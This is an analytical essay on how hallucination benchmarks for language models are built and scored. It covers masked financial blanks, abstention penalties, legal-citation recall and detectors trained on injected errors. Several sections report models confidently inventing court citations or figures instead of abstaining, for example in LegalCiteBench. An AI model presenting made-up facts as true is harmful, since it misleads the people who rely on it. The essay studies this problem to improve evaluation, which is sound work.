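The pilot covers only nine companies, so a few unusual reports could have distorted its scores. Formatting errors probably distorted them too, like the units that Llama-3.3-70B often got wrong in the main part. Zhang and colleagues do not report how they scored a reply that was still invalid after the third attempt, and at temperature 0 a second attempt is usually much like the first. If they marked these replies wrong, the benchmark counted formatting errors as hallucinations. Gemma-3-12B's score of 15.2% is therefore weak evidence that it hallucinates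 85% of the time.

### Twenty blanks that no model filled

For the best models, faulty blanks are a bigger concern than formatting. Claude Sonnet 4 missed about 106 of the main part's 2,406 blanks, and at the pilot's noise rate, about 92 of those 2,406 would be faulty. The published scores point to a group of blanks worth checking, though they don't show which ones are faulty.

Every model probably missed the 20 blanks without a reasoning type. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores for the four types imply about 2,210 correct answers. Dividing that by all 2,406 blanks gives 91.9%, its published overall score, while dividing by the 2,386 blanks with a type gives 92.6%. The scores of 14 other models also fit if all 20 count as wrong.

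The exception is Claude Sonnet 4, whose type scores imply an overall accuracy of 92.2%, not the published 95.6%. One of its figures is probably a misprint, most likely the 82.6% on comparative calculations, which would have to be about 95.6% to fit the others. Anyone quoting 82.6% as evidence that Claude struggles with year-to-year comparisons should first check it against the individual results.

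All three judge models had approved each of the 20 blanks when they could see the figure, but neither they nor the 13 other models could restore it. Some of these blanks may just be hard, but the models would also all fail if the gold answer were wrong or the sentence had a second correct reading. An analyst could check 20 blanks quickly, and the check becomes more useful as models improve, because faulty blanks then account for a larger share of the remaining errors.

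### Ten difficult calculations

Zhang and colleagues conclude that even the best models fail on 10–20% of the most complex calculations, and call this a critical barrier to financial use. The figure comes from ten blanks, of which Gemini 2.5 Pro filled nine correctly and Claude Sonnet 4 filled eight, so one blank separates 10% from 20%. For a score of nine out of ten, the 95% confidence interval is about 55% to nearly 100%.

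Other results also show that such small samples are unstable. GPT-4.1-mini filled seven of the ten blanks, while the larger GPT-4.1 filled only three. On the pilot's eight multivariate blanks, Claude filled three and Gemini six. The true failure rate could also be much higher than 20%, because the 20 blanks without a type may include difficult calculations. If all 20 were multivariate, Gemini would have filled 9 of 30.

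The broader claim, that accuracy falls as reasoning gets more complex, has better support in the pilot than in the main part. In the pilot, where experts assigned the types, all 16 models did better on direct lookups than on comparative or bivariate calculations. In the main part, seven of the 16 showed the opposite pattern. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, scored 91.8% on lookups, 94.0% on comparative calculations and 96.3% on bivariate ones.

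The way the main part assigns types may be responsible, because it leaves out any calculation that no model got right. Calculated answers may also more often be percentages, which have no currency or scale word to get wrong. Comparing the models on percentages alone would test the second explanation.

### One blank, many wrong answers

The Mohawk Commons blank shows that very different answers can get the same verdict. To find what the fund paid for its 90% interest, a model has to work out the mortgage from the table (7.2 ÷ 0.181, in millions of dollars), subtract it from the shopping center's price of $62.1 million, and take 90% of the rest. The exact result is $20.1 million, but the gold answer is $20.2 million, which only Gemini 2.5 Pro gave. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 ignored the debt and answered $55.9 million, which is 90% of the price. The table lists these two real answers with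 some imagined ones, scored by the rule that Zhang and colleagues describe.

| Reply | How a model could reach it | What went wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20.2 million | Shortens the debt to $39.7 million | Nothing serious | Right |
| $20.1 million | Calculates exactly | The gold answer is too narrow | Wrong |
| $20 million | Rounds a good calculation, or guesses | Impossible to tell | Right |
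| $20.9 million | Divides 7.2 by 0.181 and gets 38.9 | Miscalculation | Wrong |
| $40.3 million | Takes the debt and ownership share from the row for another property, Gotham | Misreading | Wrong |
| $55.9 million | Takes 90% of the price | Wrong method | Wrong |
| $35 million | Picks a plausible amount | Guess | Wrong |

The $55.9 million reply is hard to classify. Zhang and colleagues describe it as a prediction that the model did not ground in the numerical data, but both models correctly multiplied two real figures from the sentence, although this gave the wrong quantity. The intended method also assumes that the venture already had the loan when the fund paid for its interest. The paper's shortened table gives the loan's due date but not its start date, so a careful analyst might decline to give a figure.

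FAITH already requires each model to write out its steps and list the metrics and tables it used, so a tester can separate many of these cases. A program could look up each figure in the table the model cites, then repeat the calculation. A figure that isn't in the cited table suggests a misreading or an invention, and a result that doesn't follow from the figures is a miscalculation. If both checks pass and the answer still differs from the gold answer, the method may be wrong or the blank may be faulty, and a person has to decide which.

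The model's written reasoning would be more informative than its final figure, but not conclusive, because it can differ from the process that produced the answer. Zhang and colleagues criticise earlier financial benchmarks for checking only the final answer, since a model can reach a correct figure through faulty reasoning, but their own accuracy scores have the same limitation.

### When an error is a hallucination

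The case for calling every wrong fill a hallucination is practical. The model had the tables but filled in a figure they don't support. Someone who relies on "$55.9 million" is misled whether the model invented the amount or used the wrong method. A program can also apply this rule without having to infer how the model produced the figure.

The opposing argument is that "hallucination" should describe false claims that a model presents as fact, and that other mistakes need a different name because they need different remedies. For instance, a calculator could prevent a miscalculation but not an invented figure.

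Both positions appear in *Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026), a competition to detect hallucinations in Arabic answers to questions, which combined two datasets. For the first, HalluScore, two annotators labelled 14,059 answers from 17 models. They marked a fabricated claim as a hallucination if the model presented it as fact. If the model gave a wrong answer but expressed uncertainty, they marked it as an error instead. In the second, HalluTruthQA, an answer counts as hallucinated if it contains any incorrect or unsupported claim, even if its main conclusion is right.

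Annotators agreed very closely on both datasets, with a kappa of at least 0.94 for every model in HalluScore and 0.92 in HalluTruthQA. People can evidently apply either rule consistently, so high agreement doesn't show which rule is better.

Combining the rules may have affected the results. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the best system for detecting hallucinations in answers to new questions scored 94.1 on development data that mixed the two datasets, but only 77.2 on test data from HalluScore alone. Alansari and colleagues plausibly attribute the drop to HalluScore's harder questions, but the different treatment of uncertain answers could also have contributed.

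In another of their examples, the annotators marked an answer as a hallucination even though it gave the correct year. The question was in which year the poet Nizar Qabbani graduated from Cairo University, and the reference answer is that he graduated from the University of Damascus in 1945. A model replied "In the year 1945". The annotators presumably marked this as a hallucination because the reply left the false claim about Cairo uncorrected. A program that compared only the year would have marked it correct.

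For masked spans, HalluScore's rule fits the definition of hallucination better, because a model that marks a figure as uncertain isn't presenting it as fact. But FAITH can't apply this rule, because its scoring program compares only the final answer. If a model writes in its reasoning that the tables don't give the amount and that $35 million is only an estimate, then enters "$35 million" as its answer, the warning doesn't affect its score. FAITH's results are therefore easier to defend as error rates than as hallucination rates.

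### What a guess is worth

FAITH's prompt doesn't include an option to decline. An empty reply and a wrong one both score zero, so guessing can't lower a model's score when it can't find the figure.

A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Suppose a correct fill earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong fill costs λ points. If p is the chance that the model's best answer is right, the expected score for answering is

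p − λ(1 − p)

The expected score of a guess is positive only when p, its chance of being right, is greater than λ / (1 + λ), where λ is the penalty for a wrong answer. Plain accuracy sets λ to 0, so guessing is better than abstaining whenever there is any chance of success. With λ = 1, guessing is better only when the chance is above 50%, and a guess with a 30% chance has an expected score of −0.4, worse than abstaining. With λ = 9, the chance must be above 90%.

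The penalty should reflect how harmful a wrong figure would be in practice, and the prompt has to state the penalty. Otherwise the benchmark would penalize a model for answering when it had reason to think every blank needed an answer. Even with a clear prompt, the score measures both how much the model can work out and how well it judges its chances of being right, so the builder should also publish the number of right, wrong and missing answers.

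### Legal citations from memory

In legal research, it is far better for a model to abstain than to confidently invent a case, because courts can penalise lawyers who cite cases that don't exist. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) tested 21 models on citations from 1,000 American court opinions, without giving them the opinions or a search tool. In the main recovery task, the model reads a lawyer's question based on one of the opinions and has to list the cases the court cited. In a second version, the model also sees two to four of the citations and has to list the rest. Each version has 4,899 questions.

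One question concerns a passenger in New Jersey whose car the police searched without a warrant. The reference list has more than a dozen entries such as "203 N.J. 328", which gives the volume, the series of law reports and the page. The score is F1, which combines precision P (the share of the model's citations that are on the list) with recall R (the share of the list that the model found):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

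Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best scores, 6.80 out of 100 when given no citations and 6.35 when given some. A limit of 400 tokens per reply may have lowered the scores by cutting off long lists, but it can't explain results this poor.

The task is related to masking because the answers come from a real document, so nobody had to write them. But a language model wrote the question from a summary of the opinion, so the question doesn't include the surrounding argument as a masked passage would, and the answer is a whole list instead of one span. The test also measures what models recall from training, so its failures are closer to extrinsic hallucination than FAITH's are.

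As with the Australian citation blanks, a model that cites a real and relevant case gets no credit if this court didn't cite it. Chen and colleagues had reviewers examine a sample of the citations that weren't on the lists and sort them into four groups:

- cases that don't exist or that the reviewers couldn't verify
- real cases with a mistake in the citation
- real cases that don't help with the question
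- real cases that may be relevant but that the court didn't cite

The audit is the right way to separate invented citations from real ones that differ from the court's, but the account of it gives no counts. The low scores therefore show only that models can't reproduce a court's citations from memory, not how many of the models' citations were invented.

To measure how often a failing model names a case instead of abstaining, Chen and colleagues define the Misleading Answer Rate:

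MAR = Σ 1[sᵢ ≤ 40 and reply i names a citation or case] / Σ 1[sᵢ ≤ 40]

Here sᵢ is the score of reply i out of 100, and 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The rate covers the two recovery tasks and a third task, identifying a case from an anonymous description. It was above 94% for 20 of the 21 models and 89.24% for the other, GPT-5-mini.

"Misleading" is too strong a word for some of these replies. If a court cited 20 cases and a model correctly lists five of them, precision is 100% and recall is 25%. The score is then exactly 40, and the reply counts as misleading although everything in it is correct. The formula also divides by the number of failures, not the number of questions, so the rate is useful only alongside the share of questions the model fails. A model that fails ten times in 1,000 and names a case each time has a rate of 100%. One that fails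 900 times and names a case in 810 of them has a rate of 90%, although it gives far more misleading replies.

The original prompt told models to act as legal research experts and list the relevant citations directly, which encourages them to answer. Chen and colleagues then added an instruction telling three open models not to guess if they were uncertain about a citation.

| Model | MAR, original prompt | MAR, told not to guess | Abstentions when told not to guess |
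|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 89.8% | 69.9% | 30.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100.0% | 62.7% | 37.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 100.0% | 98.3% | 1.7% |

The instruction made Qwen and Llama abstain on about a third of the questions, but it had almost no effect on Mistral. None of the three gave noticeably more correct citations. In each row, the last two figures add up to 100%, as expected if nearly every reply was either an abstention or a failure. Abstaining on every question would have been close to ideal for these models, so even Llama abstained far too rarely.

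### Blanks that have no answer

A test of abstention needs questions on which abstaining is correct. Benchmark builders who mask spans generate many such questions (nearly three quarters of the spans in FAITH's pilot study) but discard them. They could instead keep these blanks, tell the model that some blanks can't be filled from the context, and count any figure it supplies for the unanswerable ones as unsupported.

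The labels for this test could be cleaner than the benchmark's. All three judge models rejected 627 of the pilot's spans, and the experts disagreed on only one, an error rate of about 0.2%, compared with 3.8% for the spans all three approved. If the same proportions held in the main part, the three judges rejected about 5,250 spans there. The project page, *FAITH Hallucination Benchmark*, gives counts only for answerable spans, so a builder may have to run the program again to get the others.

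The rejected spans still need some sorting. Phone numbers and other non-financial figures would make poor test items. The judges were also prompted to check only whether the tables support a figure, while a model that fills a blank can use the rest of the sentence too. In the example with two sales figures, the percentage can be calculated from them. A program could look for such cases by trying simple calculations on the visible figures.

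A model might fill an unanswerable blank with the correct figure because it has memorized the report. The context doesn't support the figure, so the model has failed to follow an instruction to use only the context, but it hasn't invented anything. The builder should compare replies with the hidden text and report those that match it separately from the wrong ones.

*Seeing is Believing?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar test built from images of documents. The benchmark, KIE-HVQA, has 400 test items based on identity cards, receipts and other documents, with some characters blurred or covered. The model has to copy every character that a person could still read and leave a space for each one that nobody could. In one example, a mark partly covers the "e" in "Beautiful" and completely hides the "t" and "i". The correct reply includes the "e" and leaves spaces for the two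 hidden letters. A model that writes the whole word has guessed from its knowledge of English. The guess would be right here, but guessing hidden characters in an identity number would produce false digits.

KIE-HVQA scores clear characters, damaged characters and the final answer separately. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 35.0%, the best result among the existing models, and GPT-4o averaged 30.2%. A model with about 7 billion parameters that He and colleagues trained for the task reached 58.1%. Its scores on ordinary documents and scenes stayed within two points of the base model's, so learning to leave gaps didn't noticeably worsen its reading.

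The results for the other models are harder to interpret. GPT-4o scored 22.8% on clear characters and 36.1% on damaged ones, though it is unlikely to read damaged text better than clear text. The low scores may partly reflect difficulty with the unusual answer format. The damaged category also mixes characters that a model should read with those it should leave blank, so the score doesn't measure correct refusals alone. The smallest and largest of the three Qwen2.5-VL models have identical results in every column, which looks like a copying error.

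### Scoring refusals and correct fills together

A benchmark with unanswerable blanks also needs answerable ones, because a model can avoid every fabrication by never answering. The table shows results for three hypothetical models on 100 answerable and 100 unanswerable blanks.

| Result | Always answers | Always abstains | Selective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable: correct | 95 | 0 | 88 |
| Answerable: wrong | 5 | 0 | 2 |
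| Answerable: abstains | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| Unanswerable: gives a figure | 100 | 0 | 12 |
| Unanswerable: abstains | 0 | 100 | 88 |

The model that always answers looks best when tested only on answerable blanks, and the model that always abstains, which is useless, looks best on only unanswerable ones. It takes results on both sets to show that the selective model is the one most people would want. You can't tell from FAITH's published scores whether a model always answers or is a selective one that is equally good at reading tables.

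*Not All Needles Are Found* (Ebrahimzadeh and Salili, 2026) measured this trade-off in real models. The researchers inserted invented facts into long texts made from Balzac's novels and asked 30 questions about each text. One prompt asked for the most logical answer, and a stricter one told the model to say when the text did not contain the answer. The table gives the results in percent, averaged over all text lengths. "Facts found" is accuracy on questions whose answer appears word for word in the text, and a faithfulness of 100% means that the model fabricated nothing.

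| Model | Facts found: ordinary prompt | Facts found: strict prompt | Faithfulness: ordinary prompt | Faithfulness: strict prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 96.4 | 90.3 | 74.1 | 89.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 99.4 | 98.7 | 86.7 | 91.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98.4 | 98.0 | 86.5 | 87.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.7 | 78.8 | 83.2 | 82.4 |

The strict prompt made GPT-5-mini much more faithful, but the model also began to refuse questions that the text answered. The share of facts it found fell most, from 89% to 72%, when the text filled its whole context window of 272,000 tokens. DeepSeek's faithfulness rose by 4.5 points with almost no such loss, while the prompt hardly affected Gemini or Claude. GPT-5-mini graded all the answers, including its own, so small differences between models should be treated with some caution.

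Ebrahimzadeh and Salili call the lost accuracy a "safety tax". FAITH's context is far shorter, at about 13,000 characters, so the loss there might be small. A builder can measure the loss by running the answerable blanks twice, allowing the model to abstain only the first time. The blanks it fills correctly only when it has to answer show how much useful information it withholds when it can abstain, though some of those fills will be lucky guesses.

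## Filling the blanks with a model to test detectors

To test a detector, a builder has a second model fill the blank in a true text. A program then compares the result with the original and labels the changed words as hallucinated. This requires no human labeling, provided that every change makes the text false.

### One sentence, three fillings

Suppose an oil company's report contains the sentence "The company drilled all 12 wells in Texas", and a table gives the place and year of each well. A program hides "Texas", and the model could fill the blank in at least three ways.

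| Filling | Changed words | Label from the comparison | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio | Ohio | Hallucinated | Hallucinated |
| the state of Texas | the state of | Hallucinated | Supported |
| 2023 | 2023 | Hallucinated | Supported |

Only "Ohio" is false. "The state of Texas" means the same as the original, but a word-by-word comparison still marks the three added words. "2023" changes the meaning but is true, because the table gives that year for all 12 wells. Checking this filling requires the table as well as the original sentence. A detector scored by word-by-word comparison would lose points for correctly accepting either of the last two fillings.

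### Why HADES needed crowd workers

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Token-level Reference-free Hallucination Detection Benchmark for Free-form Text Generation*, built the HADES dataset from passages of English Wikipedia. They left the first two sentences of each passage unchanged and masked words at random in the rest, masking names such as "San Diego" as a whole. BERT filled each blank by drawing from its ten most likely words, excluding the original word. The team made 20 versions of each passage and kept the one with the lowest perplexity under GPT-2, another language model. This produced about a million altered passages.

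Excluding the original word guarantees a change but not an error. In one passage, BERT replaced "working in" with "employed by" in a sentence about forced labourers in German factories, which kept the meaning intact. It also changed the meaning by replacing a plan to "disarm" the SS with one "to directly attack" it. Liu and colleagues therefore paid crowd workers to compare the altered spans with the originals. At least four workers judged each of 12,719 spans, and the team kept the 10,954 (86%) on which the workers reached consensus. Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa corrects agreement for chance, was 0.87.

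In the first rounds, the workers judged about 90% of the changes to be hallucinations, so labelling every change as one would have been wrong about 10% of the time. But Liu and colleagues wanted similar numbers of hallucinated and non-hallucinated spans, and fewer obvious cases. Over 14 rounds, they trained a detector on the labels collected so far and used it to choose the next batch. They discarded close paraphrases, spans that were easy for the detector, and many cases where BERT had swapped one name or date for another. In the finished dataset, 54.5% of the spans are hallucinated, so labelling every change as a hallucination would be wrong for 45.5% of them.

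Neither percentage is a general error rate for automatic labels, because the first depends on BERT and the second on the selection. The error rate also depends heavily on the type of word replaced. In HADES, about a third of the replaced verbs were hallucinations, compared with over 90% of the replaced names and numerical expressions. Automatic labels are therefore much more reliable in a benchmark that masks only numbers than in one that masks any word.

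The labels also have a weakness, because the workers compared two texts without checking the facts. In one example, the original sentence was about drug and alcohol problems among teenagers in a community, and BERT's version was about problems "for many in their community". HADES labels "many" as a hallucination, although the new sentence is only vaguer. The filling "2023" might get the same label. Still, having the original text made the judgements much easier. When the team tried labelling text that GPT-3 had written from scratch, the annotators had trouble agreeing.

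In HADES, the detector must classify one highlighted span as hallucinated or not. It is given neither the original text nor any source, so it has to rely on the rest of the passage and on what it learned in training. RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, was the most accurate at 72.8%. The published results imply that about 53% of the test spans are not hallucinated, so a system that always answered "not hallucinated" would be right about 53% of the time. A simple classifier reached 63.7% using only surface features, such as the part of speech and how predictable the words were. A detector can therefore achieve about half of RoBERTa's lead over a constant answer without understanding the passage.

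### Altered text for training, real errors for testing

Unreliable labels do less damage in training than in a test. Zhou, Neubig and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Hallucinated Content in Conditional Neural Sequence Generation*, used automatic labels only to train a detector for translations and summaries. They removed words from a translation or summary and had BART, a model that restores damaged text, rewrite it without seeing the source. A program then found the smallest set of edits that would turn one version into the other and marked the new words as hallucinated. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that these labels aren't always correct.

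They tested on real output with human labels. Three bilingual annotators marked the unsupported words in two systems' translations of 250 Chinese sentences. For summaries, they reused existing labels on the output of four systems that had each summarised 500 BBC articles. Agreement was moderate for translations (kappa 0.54 to 0.58) and high for summaries (0.79 to 0.83).

The table gives F1 scores out of 100. The column for flagging every word is calculated from the published share of hallucinated words. One of the simple rules is to flag any word that has no match or synonym in the source.

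| System that wrote the text | Hallucinated words | Flag every word | Best simple rule | Trained detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TranS2S (translation) | 18.1% | 30.7 | 29.5 | 65.8 |
| MBART (translation) | 11.1% | 20.0 | 9.9 | 41.9 |
| PtGen (summary) | 46.1% | 63.1 | 59.5 | 63.7 |
| TConvS2S (summary) | 52.9% | 69.2 | 63.7 | 65.9 |
| TranS2S (summary) | 46.7% | 63.7 | 58.7 | 61.7 |
| BERTS2S (summary) | 37.5% | 54.6 | 55.1 | 55.5 |

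On translations, the detector clearly learned something from the altered text that also applied to real errors. On summaries, it did about as well as flagging every word. It still beat random guessing on PtGen's summaries, where 57% of the words it flagged were hallucinated, compared with 46% of all words. Zhou and colleagues suggest it did poorly because it could read only 512 tokens, which cut off part of the article.

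They also found that the text has to be true before it is altered. For translations, they got slightly better results by altering a translation system's output instead of the reference translation. When they did the same with a summarisation system's output, F1 on the TranS2S summaries fell from 61.7 to 38.2. They attribute much of the drop to hallucinations already in those summaries. BART left some in place, and the program labelled them faithful because they hadn't changed.

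### Telling a model to make a mistake

When a model fills a random blank, the benchmark builder can't choose the kind of error. Newer datasets are made by giving a model a correct answer and instructing it to insert a particular mistake.

Kovács, He and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Document Grounding*, did this for program code, the output of developer tools, and documents such as research papers and Wikipedia pages. The editing model returns pairs of short strings, one to remove and one to insert. A program makes the replacement, so the exact characters that changed are known. In one example, the model invents a function called "set_active_device" for a real software library, and only that name is labelled because the surrounding code is correct.

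The program rejects an edit if the string to remove appears more than once, if the edit changes too much of the answer, or if the supposedly invented name occurs in the source. It also rejects edits that contain giveaway words such as "incorrect". About half of the attempted edits to code pass. The collection has 74,285 new examples, half of which contain errors.

Kovács and colleagues reviewed all 2,038 code examples in the test set. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged possible problems, a second round judged the flagged examples without seeing the first verdicts, and the team settled the remaining disputes by consulting the original code. They upheld 41 of 44 disputed hallucinations. They removed 23 examples, reclassified 5 as clean and narrowed the boundaries of 235 labels, roughly an eighth of all labels in the code test. The program had recorded exactly which words changed, but some of those words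 were not part of the error.

The review was less thorough than independent labelling by several people, because people may never have seen problems that Claude missed. The other new test sets, for tool output and documents, had only automatic checks.

*FRED* (Tan, Huang and Wu, 2025) used models to insert errors into answers to questions about company reports. The models wrapped each error in tags that give its type and, for short replacements, the original words. In one example, the due date of some bonds changes from September 2018 to August 2008. Tan and colleagues discarded answers with broken tags or changes outside the tags, then trained several small models on up to 36,000 examples. The best, a version of Microsoft's Phi-4, scored an F1 of 97.5 for recognising passages with errors, while OpenAI's o3 scored 90.3 without special training.

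Some of Phi-4's advantage probably comes from learning how the dataset labels errors. The gap is much larger when the model also has to name the type of error (93.8 against 71.9). o3 recognised 94.5% of the passages with errors but correctly identified only 18.9% of the "contradictory" ones, so it must have found many of those errors and labelled them as another type. On correcting the text, two of three grading models scored o3 higher, and the third scored Phi-4 higher by less than half a point. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that they evaluated their models only on synthetic errors.

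### Errors that arithmetic can confirm

In financial tables, a program can often prove that a change created an error. If three divisions have sales of $200 million, $180 million and $158 million and the table gives a total of $538 million, changing any one of the four figures means the sales no longer add up to the total. *FinVerBench* defines a set of financial statements as containing an error only if it violates at least one rule that should hold within or between the statements. This definition excludes harmless changes of wording, but it also excludes false figures that no rule connects to anything else.

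In *SEC-FinTables*, Ke, Wu and colleagues (2026) apply the idea on a large scale. Their benchmark labels individual cells in 103,395 tables, some real and some with injected errors such as totals that don't match their components. They find that current models can only partly detect these inconsistencies.

Real documents can also contain errors before anyone edits them. For *On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents*, Lovering, Ebner and colleagues had experts insert inconsistencies by hand into long technical documents. GPT-5 did best, finding 64% of them, but it also reported problems that nobody had inserted. Kensho's article about the same benchmark, *Can LLMs be trusted to automatically detect inconsistencies within documents?*, reports that financial experts confirmed more than half of the extra findings they analysed as genuine inconsistencies in the original documents. An automatic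 scorer would have counted these as false alarms, so a builder should have someone read a sample of a strong detector's apparent false alarms before publishing its precision.

### Traces of the editing model

A detector can find injected errors without checking any facts if it learns to recognise patterns typical of the model that inserted them. One of FRED's inserted sentences reads, "The bond proceeds were primarily used to fund confidential environmental initiatives." A reader would suspect this sentence without opening the company's report, because companies rarely describe their environmental projects as confidential.

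A small edit can also make a text contradict itself. If "Sales rose 8% to $538 million from $497 million" is changed to say $638 million, a detector can find the error by calculating the growth rate from the two sales figures in the sentence. A model that misreads a table may instead calculate the growth rate from the wrong figure, so the sentence is consistent but wrong.

HADES has some protection against this problem because BERT wrote all the highlighted spans, including the harmless ones. A detector that only recognised BERT's style could not tell the hallucinated spans from the harmless ones. However, BERT assigned higher probabilities on average to the hallucinated replacements than to the harmless ones. This is the reverse of what one would expect from human writing, and a detector could exploit it.

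Tan and colleagues used three editing models and varied the examples in their prompts so that their detector would depend less on any one model's patterns, but they made the training and test data by the same procedure. Kovács and colleagues also used the same editing model for code in both training and testing. Their detector scored an F1 of 60.2 on code, while the best general model they tried without training scored 21.6. They explain that general models tend to flag correct new code as unsupported. That probably accounts for much of the gap, but some of it could come from the detector having learned the editing model's patterns.

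Two experiments would help separate these explanations. A builder could remove the source and rerun the detector, since any errors it still finds are ones it can recognise without evidence. The builder could also have a different model make the edits in the test set and see how far the score falls.

### Do detectors also find natural errors?

Kovács and colleagues tested one detector on both injected and natural errors. Its F1 on injected errors was 86.6 in software documentation, 81.7 in Wikipedia, 74.9 in research papers, 71.9 in tool output and 60.2 in code. It scored 57.4 on RAGTruth, where people marked the errors in real model output, even though it had also trained on RAGTruth examples. The natural errors were the hardest, but only slightly harder than the injected ones in code. Human annotators are also less consistent about where an error starts and ends, which lowers the score regardless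 of how hard the error is to notice.

Huang and Lane tested several detectors on real output with human labels. The table gives the detectors' word-level F1 scores, out of 100, on three sets of summaries and averaged over six kinds of task. The "Zhou" column uses the summary data described above.

| Detector | Training data | RAGTruth | FaithBench | Zhou | Six-task average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
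| FAVA | Synthetic errors | 76.1 | 31.0 | 22.8 | 38.1 |
| PsiloQA | Synthetic data | 5.3 | 22.5 | 54.7 | 23.9 |
| RAGTruth detector | Human labels | 83.5 | 32.3 | 35.7 | 51.8 |
| LettuceDetect | Human labels | 69.5 | 30.7 | 55.9 | 48.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | None for this task | 54.1 | 38.7 | 51.4 | 49.8 |

The two detectors trained on synthetic data have the lowest averages. But the other two trained detectors were trained on RAGTruth, which supplies about 41% of the test examples, and they do much worse on the other summaries. Training on human labels doesn't guarantee that a detector will work on new data.

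FAVA scores 76.1 on RAGTruth, beating LettuceDetect on the kind of data LettuceDetect was trained on, but the scoring may exaggerate how well FAVA's training on synthetic errors transfers. Only 3% of the words in those summaries are hallucinated, and a detector apparently gets full credit for flagging nothing in a clean summary. FAVA's low score on the Zhou summaries, where nearly half the words are hallucinated, is consistent with it flagging too little.

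PsiloQA has the opposite problem. Huang and Lane point out that 96% of its training examples contain hallucinations, and a detector trained on it flags far too much when errors are rare. Even a balanced test can hide this weakness. For example, a detector might catch 90% of the answers with errors and wrongly flag 5% of the clean ones. If half the answers contain errors, about 95% of its flags are correct, but if only 5% do, as might happen in ordinary use, fewer than half are.

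Synthetic training data can still work. MiniCheck, which judges whole sentences and was also trained on synthetic data, averaged 63.2 at the sentence level, almost the same as the two detectors trained on human labels, which both averaged 63.8. GPT-5-mini beat all three with 69.1. These detectors differ in size and design as well as in training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of injected errors. Isolating it would require training two copies of the same model, one on injected errors and the other on the same number of natural errors from the same task.

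Benchmarks like FAITH could supply natural errors with little extra work. When GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 answered "$55.9 million" for the fund's payment in the Mohawk Commons example, they made the error while attempting the task rather than because they were told to insert one. A builder could put such wrong answers back into their sentences and give the sentences to a detector along with the tables. The position of each error is already known, and the text has no patterns introduced by an editing model. Someone would still have to remove the answers that were marked wrong only because the gold answer was faulty.

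## Cost, size and quality compared with hand-made datasets

FAITH takes its labels from existing text, while other benchmark builders pay people for labels or have a model write them. Eleven finance professionals wrote the questions for *FinQA* (2021), which, like FAITH, uses the reports of S&P 500 companies. In *RAGTruth* (2024), Niu, Wu and colleagues paid annotators to mark the hallucinated words in responses that six models had written from a supplied text. Bao, Li and colleagues did the same in *FaithBench* (2024) for summaries on which automatic detectors disagreed.

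Two automatically built datasets don't use masking. *When Models Lie, We Learn* (Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues, 2025) describes PsiloQA, in which GPT-4o marks the errors in other models' answers. In HalluLens, a model writes new questions from Wikipedia for each evaluation.

| Dataset | Size | What the labels cover | Who made the labels | Stated cost or quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAITH | 2,406 blanks, 453 companies | One hidden figure per blank | The companies, with three models as filter | Expert kappa of 0.905 in the pilot |
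| FinQA | 8,281 questions | Answers that need a calculation | 11 finance experts | About $2 a question, 93% agreement |
| RAGTruth | 17,790 responses | 14,289 hallucinated spans | Two annotators per response | $25 an hour, 91.8% agreement on responses and 78.8% on spans |
| FaithBench | 750 summaries | Hallucinated spans, by severity | 11 annotators, mostly specialists | Alpha of 0.748 for clear cases, 0.58 with borderline ones |
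| PsiloQA | 70,044 answers, 14 languages | Hallucinated spans | GPT-4o | $535 |
| HalluLens, short questions | 5,000 per evaluation | Answers of up to ten words | A language model | 97.2% of a sample of answers correct |

FinQA's size and agreement rate come from *GPT-3 Models are Few-Shot Financial Reasoners* (2023). FaithBench's agreement figures are for its first version, which had 660 summaries. The current version has 75 articles with ten summaries each, according to *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025).

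The sizes aren't directly comparable, because a FAITH item tests one figure, while a RAGTruth response averages 131 words and can contain several errors or none. Size is also a poor guide to quality. BookTest, a fill-in-the-blank collection from 2016, has 14.1 million questions, nearly 6,000 times as many as FAITH and too many for anyone to check by hand.

### The price of marking errors

To make PsiloQA, GPT-4o wrote questions and answers from Wikipedia passages in 14 languages. Another 24 models then answered the questions without seeing the passages, so many of their answers contained natural errors. GPT-4o compared each answer with the passage and its own reference answer, and tagged the words that were inconsistent with them. Automatic filters removed 6,575 examples, such as subjective questions and refusals.

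Rykov and colleagues put the cost of labelling PsiloQA with GPT-4o at $535, and roughly estimate the cost of labelling the question-answering part of RAGTruth by hand at $3,000. The difference per example is much larger, because that part of RAGTruth has only 5,934 responses. By that estimate, each response cost about 50 cents to label, compared with less than one cent in PsiloQA.

The $3,000 figure is probably too low. At $25 an hour it pays for 120 hours, and two annotators had to label every response, which leaves 36 seconds per labelling. The responses average 119 words, so the annotators would have had time for little more than reading them. At two minutes per labelling, the cost would be about $9,900.

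GPT-4o's labels are reasonably close to human ones. Rykov and colleagues compared its marks with those of three annotators on 100 English examples. They measured overlap as the number of characters marked in both sets divided by the number marked in either. The overlap averaged 76.8% between pairs of annotators and was 71.0% between GPT-4o and the annotators' combined marks. However, the annotators used the same instructions as GPT-4o, which may have made their marks more alike. The check also did not cover the other languages, which make up about two thirds of the dataset.

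Reports also differ on how many PsiloQA examples are free of hallucinations. Rykov and colleagues count about 14,000 such answers, roughly a fifth of the dataset. Huang and Lane report that 96% of its training examples contain hallucinations, which would leave far fewer clean ones, though they may have used a different version. It is worth counting the clean examples before training a detector on PsiloQA.

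### What FAITH's filter costs

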